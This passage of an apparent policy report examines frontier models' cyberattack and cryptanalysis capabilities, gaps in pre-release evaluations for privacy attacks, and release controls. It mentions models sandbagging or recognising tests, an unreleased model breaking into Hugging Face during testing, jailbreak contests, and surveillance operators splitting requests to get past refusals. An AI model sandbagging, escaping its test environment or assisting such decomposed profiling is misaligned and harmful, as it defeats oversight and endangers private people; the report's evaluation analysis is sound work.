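Mythos Preview had outgrown many of the existing tests. It solved every challenge that Anthropic gave it from Cybench, a standard collection of hacking exercises. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, reported its results on three harder tests:

- ExploitBench uses 41 flaws, since repaired, in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview was able to run its own code by exploiting 21 of them. No other model managed this even once with the same setup, and one managed it twice with its developer's private tools.
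- ExploitGym uses 898 repaired flaws in widely used software. With two hours for each and some defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157.
- SCONE-bench uses smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview successfully attacked all 12 contracts in a simulation and took $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model.

Anthropic ran its own models on these tests, but university researchers designed the first two, and ExploitBench's designers verified the results. The table compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, which came out earlier the same year.

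| Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger a known flaw from a description (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |
| Turn a known flaw into a working exploit (ExploitGym) | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |
| Run the attacker's code in Chrome's JavaScript software (ExploitBench) | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| Complete The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

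The models performed fairly similarly on tasks that involved only part of an attack, but very differently on tasks that required all of it. One would expect this if small gains in reliability compound over many steps, as they do in Sinha and colleagues' arithmetic.

Scoring partial progress might have given some warning. ExploitBench gives credit for 16 separate abilities that an attacker may need, and Opus 4.6 had already begun to make progress on some of them. A developer with such a test in February might have guessed that complete exploits were not far off. But ExploitBench came out only after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

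### Was the jump exaggerated?

Some people suspected that Anthropic called its product dangerous to advertise it. The security writer Bruce Schneier was more generous about the company's motives, but *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argued that there was no reason to think the model was unique and that the size of the advance was unclear.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, mostly of writing exploits, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April was much stronger than an early internal version, whose results had led some sceptics to think that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good.

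It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better than older models at finding flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on them.

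There is some evidence for this. The startup AISLE claimed that even small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had already checked it with other AI tools. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than those tools.

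So Schneier's doubt about the size of the advance still seems reasonable for finding vulnerabilities, but not for exploiting them. He was probably right that the model would not stay unique. Cheng and colleagues expected models of similar ability to become widely available within 6 to 12 months.

### General improvement or direct training?

If Anthropic is right about where these skills came from, any developer who builds a good enough coding model should expect it to develop similar ones. But Anthropic may instead have trained Mythos Preview directly on cyberattacks.

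Developers now improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Cyberattacks suit this method well because a computer can check whether an attack succeeded, and there is plenty of free software to practise on. Anthropic already had systems for training coding agents and for testing models' hacking skills, so it would have had little trouble turning such attacks into training tasks.

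The pattern of improvement might also point to direct training. Mythos Preview improved much more at cyberattacks than at most other things, and when a model suddenly gets better at one skill, it's usually because its developer worked on that skill.

This last argument is weaker than it looks. An exploit works only if many steps go right, so a moderate general improvement could cause a large jump in success. There is also good evidence that the model improved generally. In Anthropic's later photograph tests, Mythos Preview was much more accurate than the newer Opus 5, and it is hard to see how practice at hacking would help with that. Anthropic also reported in the system card that its models' overall scores rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period before Mythos Preview as they had earlier, depending on where it placed the turning point. It attributed the faster rise to advances by human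 researchers, which it did not describe.

Direct training could still be part of the explanation. Anthropic knows what it trained the model on, so its denial deserves some weight, but the word "explicitly" means it may still have trained the model on related tasks. A model that practises finding and repairing bugs will learn much of what an attacker needs to know, even if nobody rewards it for an attack.

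Several kinds of evidence would help to decide between them:

- Anthropic could let an outside auditor inspect its training tasks and check whether any of them rewarded a working exploit.
- It could train two copies of a model from the same starting point, leave security tasks out of one copy's training, and compare their scores on ExploitGym. This would be the most convincing test, but also an expensive one.
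- It could test saved versions of Mythos Preview from different stages of training. A jump that came just after the model started practising on security tasks would suggest direct training.
- Outsiders could compare models from many companies. If models with similar coding skills differ widely in their ability to write exploits, targeted training is probably responsible for some of the difference.

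Developers can avoid the danger by leaving one kind of task out of training if direct training caused the ability, but not if general improvement did. Direct training would also make Mythos Preview a poor example of an ability that nobody intended. But an ability that comes from direct training might be easier to copy, because other developers could build similar tasks and train smaller open-weight models on them.

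### The lattice results

Cryptography protects messages and identities with mathematical problems that are too hard for an attacker to solve. Models also became better at attacking these problems in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, and to improve an attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

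Experts had reviewed HAWK for more than two years. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, the model found its attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The researcher in charge had studied theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and he mostly managed the project. Someone with no mathematical background and a small budget probably could not have done the same.

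On November 30, Anthropic published further results from an unreleased internal Claude model, this time on lattices, which are regular grids of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Some newer encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the grid point closest to a given point. Cryptographers developed this encryption because a large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break the older methods that protect most of the internet.

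Two of the new US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices with a repeating structure. The structure makes encryption faster, but it could also help an attacker. The internal model found a quantum algorithm that exploits it. For a fixed number of structured components, each of size n, the algorithm's running time grows roughly as:

n^(c log n)

Here c is a constant that depends on the number of components. As n grows, this expression eventually becomes much smaller than an exponential such as 2ⁿ, so making the components larger adds less security than cryptographers had believed. But this may only happen when n is very large. Suppose, using invented figures, that an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes n^(20 log₂ n). The new attack is far faster when n is 4,096 (2²⁸⁸⁰ steps instead of 2⁴⁰⁹⁶) but far slower when n is 256 (2¹²⁸⁰ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶).

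The real standards keep n at 256 and add components for more security. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack requires vastly more computation than the best older attacks, which nobody is close to being able to run. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be nearly enough to break the weakest versions of the standards.

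The panel expected someone to improve the attack soon, but could not tell whether the improvements would ever matter in practice. It recommended that organisations continue switching to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can, and combine methods that rely on different mathematics. It also asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted attack and how hard the companies had tried to break them. Some of Anthropic's other results were reassuring because they strengthened the case for encryption using lattices without the special structure.

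NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said on December 3 that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its new standards. It also urged organisations to switch to them faster.

### The findings that nobody has published

Other discoveries worried the US government more than the lattice results did. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had privately told them of weaknesses in cryptography already in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the three bodies as saying that these weaknesses "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

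In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026), who writes about privacy and security, warned readers not to confuse the two. NIST expressed confidence, but it seems to have assessed only the published lattice work, and it did not name any affected system. Soghoian also collected rumours about which systems were affected. Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that P-256, a cryptographic method used across much of the internet, was broken. Neither the companies nor the government has confirmed this, and cryptographers may call a method broken when an attack is faster than it should be, even if the attack is impractical.

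In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics and were unrelated to the lattice papers or the new standards. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also planned to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

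Reports differ on whether the companies also stopped looking for weaknesses:

- VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported on December 6 that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected. They had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.
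- Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, citing Reuters, reported the next day that all three companies had paused the work. The NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances and give it a first look at findings.
- The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* adds that the possible rules include limits on what ordinary customers could do with AI models in this area.
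- On December 8, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, the NSA pushed back against the reports that it had asked for a pause.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause in their joint statement. They argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the companies' work. Both concerns are reasonable, and which matters more depends largely on how close other countries are to finding the weaknesses themselves and how well the companies can guard what they know, though outsiders have little evidence on either.

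### Why developers were better prepared than for privacy

AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, and OpenAI's safety framework has a category for cyberattacks. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview has a chapter on the subject. The card is more than 240 pages long, but its detailed table of contents has no heading for profiling people, locating photographs or unmasking pseudonymous writers. It came out about two months after Lermen and colleagues' study of deanonymization. Anthropic may have tested for these abilities privately or covered them under a broader heading.

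Tracking the risk did not let Anthropic predict it. Its tests of Opus 4.6 had shown almost no ability to write exploits without human help, but the next model was very good at it. Anthropic's formal safety policy did not require it to hold that model back, but the company decided to do so after seeing the results. Because it was already running the tests, it learned of the problem before any customer did. With profiling and photographs, by contrast, journalists, academics and ordinary users provided much of the evidence of how serious the problem was, often using models that were already open to anyone.

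Cyberattacks are also easier to test than profiling. Researchers can run an exploit to see whether it works, and a computer can often check a mathematical proof. To test profiling, researchers need real people who are willing to be investigated and to say which of the embarrassing claims about them are true.

Defenders gain from the same improvements as attackers. Carlini and colleagues point out that whatever made Mythos Preview better at exploiting flaws also made it better at repairing them. They compare the model to fuzzers, programs that feed random data into software until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now an important tool for developers securing software. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to favour defenders in the long run, though attackers might have the advantage at first. Palo Alto Networks, a security company cited by Epoch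 AI, said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's testing of its systems in under three weeks.

Private people gain less from this, because they can't repair what friends and relatives have posted about them as a company repairs its software.

Even in cryptography, some of the damage may be permanent. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. New encryption will protect future messages but not those already copied.

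## Why do tests before release miss such uses, and what would catch more of them?

Tests before release miss such uses mainly because developers test for a short list of catastrophes that doesn't include finding, unmasking or profiling private people. Even for harms on the list, testers often draw out less of a model's capability than its users later do.

### How developers build an evaluation

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's abilities and safeguards before release. The developer picks a harm, writes a threat model for it, and turns the threat model into tasks for the model. Testers then try to get the model's best performance on those tasks (called elicitation) and compare the result with a threshold.

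The middle column below follows the biological weapons example in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on its models' most dangerous abilities. The last column applies the same steps to a privacy attack, with invented details.

| Step | Biological weapons (OpenAI) | Finding someone from photographs (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a harm | Terrorists use a known biological agent | A stalker finds someone who has moved away |
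| Write a threat model | A novice with basic technical training | A former partner with no special skills and 20 of the victim's photos |
| Turn it into tasks | Questions about five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent | Find volunteers' neighbourhoods from their own social media pictures |
| Elicit the best performance | Strongest settings, almost no refusals, best supporting software | The same, with web and image search |
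| Compare with a threshold | Meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021 | The right neighbourhood for one volunteer in ten, for under $5 each |

OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. It can then commission slower studies, such as laboratory work or attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model. In August 2026 the company thought that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached OpenAI's highest threshold for cyberattacks. It ran more tests and announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model had reached that threshold.

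If nobody has thought of a use, testing misses it at the first step, shown in the first row of the table, because nobody writes tasks for it. Careful elicitation doesn't help, because it is applied to other tasks. A developer can also lose track of a use at a later step, as OpenAI apparently did when it tested how well GPT-4V located photographs but published no such test for o3. Its tests of o3 on photographs of people counted refusals, which do not measure what the model could have done if it had complied.

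### Which harms are on the list?

Under the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. Most privacy attacks would meet some of them:

- **Plausible.** Somebody must be able to describe how AI would lead to severe harm. A government might, for example, use an agent to identify thousands of anonymous critics and then imprison or kill them.
- **Measurable.** Paleka and colleagues have already measured how well an agent profiles people and what it costs.
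- **Net new.** The harm must have been out of reach with older tools, and OpenAI takes scale and cost into account. A dossier for $100 instead of roughly $2,160 might qualify.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** Nobody can make a stalker forget an address.
- **Severe.** The harm must involve death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A campaign of political killings might reach this level, but ordinary stalking, blackmail and doxxing would not.

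So most privacy attacks fail to qualify mainly because they aren't severe enough. OpenAI also excluded persuasion from the 2025 version because it didn't fit its definition of severe harm.

OpenAI deliberately set a high threshold so that the worst dangers would get the most attention, which is a reasonable way to use the time of a few specialists. It says its other safety work covers many lesser harms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is also limited to catastrophic risks, and the company leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. But a usage policy mainly lists what customers may not do. It doesn't commit the developer to checking, before release, whether a new model makes a prohibited use much easier.

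OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet new legal requirements, sets a lower threshold. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage. Privacy attacks would rarely meet this definition either, because the harm is spread over many unconnected cases. If a thousand stalkers each found one victim, they would count as a thousand incidents, each far below the threshold.

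The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated AI research, and includes an exploratory approach to models that might resist human control. The table compares the four documents.

| Risk | OpenAI, Preparedness (2025) | OpenAI, Governance | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
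| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Manipulation | No | Exploratory | No | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Under loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| Misaligned or uncontrolled AI | Research only | Yes | Yes | Exploratory |
| Locating, unmasking or profiling people | No | No | No | No |

A company may still run a test marked "no" in this table. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the company tested Mythos Preview's hacking skills at length. In September 2026 it also measured how precisely its models could identify where photographs were taken, as part of a study of military intelligence. But without a threshold, a company has made no public promise to run the test for each model or to act on a bad result.

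Some independent organisations have similar priorities. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review, is mainly about weapons and cyberattacks. The security company Gray Swan covers a wider range of risks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety results for 78 models on 17 benchmarks, sorted into nine risk areas. Four are catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The other five are security, data protection, harmful content, human–AI interaction and bias.

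"Data protection" could mean testing whether a model will profile a stranger, or only whether it leaks information a user entrusted to it. None of the benchmarks on the tracker's front page tests for profiling. They include tests of whether agents cheat on tasks, whether models flatter users, and whether attackers can get past safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. On the chemical test, an attack on GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 1.4% of the time, compared with 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon.

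This kind of test is useful only if the developer has trained the model to refuse, and OpenAI apparently had not trained GPT-4V to refuse requests to work out where a photograph was taken.

### Users get more out of a model than testers do

Developers know that a weak test can make a model look safer than it is. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation, which means trying to draw out everything a model can do, among the features that companies' policies share. But OpenAI regards any single attempt as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what people will later get the model to do.

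Testers have sometimes left out ordinary techniques. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its public record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) that some of its evaluations had not asked the model to reason step by step. Some had also not used best-of-N, in which the model answers several times and the tester keeps the best answer. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have underestimated its models by much, but step-by-step prompting was already well known, and any customer could have used it.

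Testers are also short of time. In the same review, Anthropic reported that it finished one round of tests three days late, and that the extra time let its staff improve their elicitation. It then changed the required interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. If three more days noticeably helped a team of specialists, users who have a model for a year will probably find much more.

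A test's result also depends on how much text the tester lets the model process. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt at its simulated company network. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more. The model's average score therefore shows only how it performed within that limit, which a criminal gang or a government might be able to exceed.

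Developers can also misjudge a model before they test it properly. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. No person was using the model to do harm, so the break-in was not misuse, but a developer who underestimates a model will also underestimate what a criminal could do with it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023.

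Some tests measure a model without the tools that users will have. Anthropic's photograph tests, for example, allowed no search engine, so a stalker who has one could probably do better than the results suggest.

OpenAI's framework provides for new tests when the company adds significant features to an existing model, but only if the change might take the model past a threshold for one of the tracked harms. Adding image search to a chatbot could make it much easier to find people without making the chatbot more useful for building a biological weapon, so the framework would not require a new test.

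### Tests that are too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, and it can then no longer show which model is better or how much a new one has improved. This can happen quickly. AISI reports that two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete its beginner-level hacking tasks. By April 2026, the institute thought that simulated networks without defenders would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models, and it planned to add monitoring and active defence. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) stated that progress in AI had "outpaced several practices used to manage risk".

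Saturation makes unforeseen uses harder to notice because it leaves little room for a sudden jump in scores, which is one of the few warnings a developer gets that a model might have become good at other things too. If the old model scored 97% and the new one scores 99%, the gain may be too small to attract attention, even though the new model makes a third as many mistakes and could be far better at long tasks. Specialists who are busy building harder hacking tests also have less time to think about different harms.

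### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that someone is testing it. It might refuse a harmful request in the test but accept the same request from a customer, or deliberately do a task badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework lists sandbagging as a research topic. If testers cannot find a way around it, OpenAI suggests assuming that the model is more capable than its score indicates.

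Anthropic warns in its scaling policy that models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, as a limitation, that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes. The warning appears in a chapter about models that pursue their own goals, but it also matters for misuse because developers use the same kinds of tests to check whether their safeguards work.

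Test awareness probably explains little about the privacy cases, though, because nobody tests models for them. It would matter more once developers started running such tests. A model given an obviously artificial profile of "Jane Doe, 34, accountant" may guess that it is being tested and refuse. Replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, should make a test harder to recognise.

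### What 10,000 clean trials can prove

Suppose a tester runs n trials, sees no harmful answers and wants to know how high the true rate could be. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the natural logarithm of (1 − p) is approximately −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is approximately −3. This gives np ≈ 3, or:

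p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 clean trials, the rate could therefore still be as high as 3 in 10,000. The last column below shows what each bound would allow on a hypothetical service with 10 million uses a day.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the rate | Failures a day this would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |
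| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. But to be confident of no more than one failure a day, a developer would need to run 30 million trials, about as many uses as the model gets in three days.

For very small tests, the exact formula is better than 3/n. Opus 4.6 failed to take over AISI's simulated network in all 10 attempts, which gives an upper bound of 26% on its success rate. A model that succeeded a quarter of the time would still fail all ten attempts in about 6% of such tests, so a score of 0 out of 10 is weak evidence that a model cannot do something.

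The bound also applies only if real requests resemble the ones the tester tried. Attackers deliberately choose the requests most likely to work, and a sample can miss rare uses entirely. Suppose one request in 100,000 comes from somebody trying to find a stranger's home. A random sample of 10,000 requests would have about a 90% chance of containing none of these, but a service that handles 10 million requests a day would receive about 100 of them daily. The tester could therefore see no failures in 10,000 trials without having tested this use.

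### Open-ended red teaming

In red teaming, people attack a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. Having many people do this helps. Gray Swan ran a public contest from November 16 to 27, 2026, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. They got past the models' safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. But only 1,179 of the participants, about a quarter, succeeded even once. A developer that hired five participants at random would have had about a 22% chance of choosing only people who had failed.

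The contest was a search for new ways to make models do things they should not. Finding a harmful use that nobody has listed takes different expertise. A chemist can recognise a dangerous answer about chemistry, but someone who works at a women's refuge may be the first to ask whether a model can identify a street from the view through a window. Private investigators, debt collectors and people who have run online forums would also have useful ideas. Their time would cost little compared with a laboratory study, and they could start without a finished threat model.

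Open-ended red teaming does not always need experts. In April 2025, ordinary ChatGPT users noticed within about a day how well o3 could tell where photographs were taken. A varied group of testers would probably not have needed much longer if OpenAI had asked them to look for anything that could hurt a stranger. Even when red teamers find a problem, though, they cannot show that there are no others.

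### Automated search

AI models can take over some of this work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system that looks for ways around the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic aimed for the system to find at least as much as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report such weaknesses. It compared the two on bounties that ran between April and September 2026 and declared the goal met in October, almost three months early.

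That system attacked a known filter against a known harm, so it could detect when an attack had succeeded. An automated search for unlisted abilities would have to be more open-ended. One model could generate thousands of tasks for both the new model and its predecessor to attempt. A person would then look at the tasks where the new model had improved most and consider who might misuse each ability.

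This could be cheap enough to repeat for every release, but it has several problems:

- A model that invents tasks will tend to suggest harms people have already written about.
- Many important tasks have no answer key. The program could not check a guess about where someone lives unless it already knew the address.
- Chance would produce false alarms. If each of 10,000 tasks had a 1% chance of showing a large improvement by luck, about 100 would do so even if the model had not improved at all.

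There is much less evidence for this kind of search than for automated attacks on filters. Such a search might still have helped with o3, because photographs with known locations are easy to find and a jump in accuracy would have been obvious.

### Outside testers with early access

Outside testers can find problems that a developer has missed or would prefer not to see. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three uses for them: confirming a developer's results, checking those results with independent methods, and supplying expertise that the developer lacks. The last is the most relevant to unforeseen misuse.

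Outside testers have already produced useful findings about hacking, such as AISI's results for Mythos Preview, but they tend to examine the risks that the developer or government has asked about. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. Their work covers the models' alignment (whether they behave as intended), safeguards and monitoring. It could uncover serious problems, but it isn't a search for new kinds of misuse.

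Much of the best evidence about privacy attacks has come from academics who tested models already in use. Giving such researchers access a few weeks before release would help, though probably not with every study. Recruiting 140 volunteers and having them check their dossiers takes longer than that, but researchers could prepare the test in advance and run it when they get access.

### Trials with human subjects

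None of these methods directly measures uplift. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes controlled trials that do, in which one group of people gets the model and another does not.

A trial would suit privacy attacks because the main question is how much a novice gains from the model. Researchers could give two groups of untrained people the same photographs from consenting volunteers, with one group using only a search engine and the other also using the new model. They would then compare how many people each group found, how long it took and how often it named the wrong person. Neither Bellingcat's tests nor Paleka and colleagues' comparison with professionals measured the novice's gain.

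The main disadvantages of these trials are cost and time. If 10% of people succeeded without the model and 30% with it, researchers would need about 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Detecting a smaller improvement would require many more. Developers now release models so often that they could hardly run a new trial for each one, but they could run one occasionally to check whether their quicker tests still reflect what people can do with a model.

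### A standing privacy test

Repeating a privacy test for every model would probably catch more than any of these methods alone, at least for attacks researchers already know about. Paleka and colleagues have called for tests of profiling before release, and their study suggests how one might work. Volunteers would write down facts about themselves, an agent would search for them, and the developer would record how many it found, how many it got wrong and what each correct answer cost.

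Testing a model on 100 volunteers would cost only about $7,000 in computing, at the $70 per person spent on their agent. A larger group would also give more reliable results. Their agent's score of 78% on 88 questions has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and the small number of volunteers adds further uncertainty.

The web changes, so a developer would have to run the old and new models in the same week. The Frontier Model Forum calls a comparison with an earlier model a relative capability assessment. The developer would also have to keep the questions and answers secret, as Gray Swan does with its benchmarks, so they do not end up in training data. Secrecy would also protect the volunteers, since the answer key would be a collection of dossiers on them.

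Similar tests could cover photographs and pseudonymous accounts. Developers should run them with the tools customers will have, and with refusals switched off so that they measure the model's ability as well as its safeguards. Such tests would have shown how much better o3 had become at locating photographs, but they would not reveal a kind of misuse that nobody had imagined.

### Does a developer have to list every harm?

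No developer can list every harm in advance, because people keep inventing new ones. A longer list also leaves less time to test for each harm, and many weak tests could make a model seem safer than it is.

A developer may not need to list every harm, because many of them depend on the same few abilities. Finding a stranger's home, identifying an anonymous writer and compiling a dossier all require a model to collect scattered clues and work out what they have in common. A developer could test this with harmless targets, such as identifying a ship from a holiday photo, the author of an unsigned manual, or the owner of a company registered abroad. The tests would need to cover whole tasks, because Sinha and colleagues found that a model that does each step well may still fail to combine them.

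Such a test should also measure cost. If a new model could answer the same questions for a tenth of the price, the developer would have reason to ask what else had become ten times cheaper, and for whom. If a broad test of investigative work showed a saving as large as the one Paleka and colleagues found, the developer would have good reason to look at stalking, blackmail and fraud, even if none of them was on its list.

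This reply is probably right that a broad test can give warning, but too optimistic about how much it would help developers decide what to do. New frontier models usually have better general skills than earlier ones, so an alarm based on those skills might go off at nearly every release, and developers would learn to ignore it. A high score also would not show which safeguard would stop a particular criminal. A developer could use the broad test to decide when to bring in red teamers and run more specific tests, but would still need people who understand how abuse happens.

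Some harms may depend so much on how people behave that tests before release will never reveal much about them. OpenAI takes this view of manipulation in its governance framework, arguing that monitoring after release may deal with many of the risks better than evaluations beforehand.

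## What can a developer do at release and afterwards?

A developer can limit who gets a model, block harmful requests, watch how people use the model, and report what goes wrong. Monitoring is probably the most useful against unanticipated misuse, because a developer has to make release decisions and write its first filters before it knows what the misuse will be.

### Choosing who gets the model

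Most frontier models go on sale to anyone with an account. A developer can instead release a model in stages, restrict it to vetted users, or keep it for its own staff. Anthropic combined staged release with vetting for Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it gave selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix security flaws in their software before attackers had a model as capable.

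Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access to Claude Mythos. On the day Anthropic announced the restriction, Willison (2026) supported it in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

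By May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. The table shows its progress on the serious flaws in those projects.

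| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that Anthropic sent straight to maintainers, at the maintainers' request, before anyone had checked them. Maintainers had repaired only 14% of them, partly because the usual 90 days for repairs had not yet passed. Anthropic may also have missed some repairs that maintainers made quietly. But several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. More time would not have helped these projects much without more people to do the repairs.

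Because Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, the restriction also prevented people outside the programme from using its better reasoning and programming for harmless work. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, but its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced security tools.

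The head start was also fairly short. On September 1, less than five months after Glasswing began, OpenAI announced that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Glasswing still looks worthwhile, because later attackers can't use a flaw once everyone has installed the patch.

Doing the same for privacy would be harder, because private people can't repair what others have posted about them. A developer could give social networks early access to a model so they could see which of their users it unmasks most easily. It could also hold back a feature instead of the whole model, for example by releasing a chatbot without image search.

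A staged release to ordinary users might reveal some privacy attacks early. Suppose that 10,000 people each send 10 requests a day for a month, and that one request in 100,000 comes from someone trying to find a stranger's home. The developer would receive about 30 such requests, enough to notice the problem if anyone is looking for it. Glasswing's partners would probably have sent none, because a bank's security team, for example, has little reason to search for people's homes.

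If a developer doesn't release a model at all, customers can't misuse it, but they also lose its benefits, and only the developer's staff can discover what it does. OpenAI has halted the rollout of a model over safety concerns, according to Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Withholding a model because it is good at working out where photographs were taken would probably be excessive when slightly weaker models that can also do this are already on sale.

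### Refusals and filters

Once a model is on sale, a developer can rely on its trained refusals and add a filter, usually a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks the harmful ones. Both work best when a request looks harmful, as when someone asks a chatbot to find out where his ex-wife lives now. A request to summarise some forum posts looks harmless, although summarising posts is the first stage of Lermen and colleagues' method for identifying the anonymous people who wrote them. An attacker can also ask for each stage separately, from different accounts if necessary.

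Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how two Iranian surveillance units used Claude. Claude refused their explicit requests to profile people but often helped them write surveillance software. One program, a browser extension that posed as a tool for prayer times, collected the identities of social media users. A programmer with legitimate aims might ask for much of the same code.

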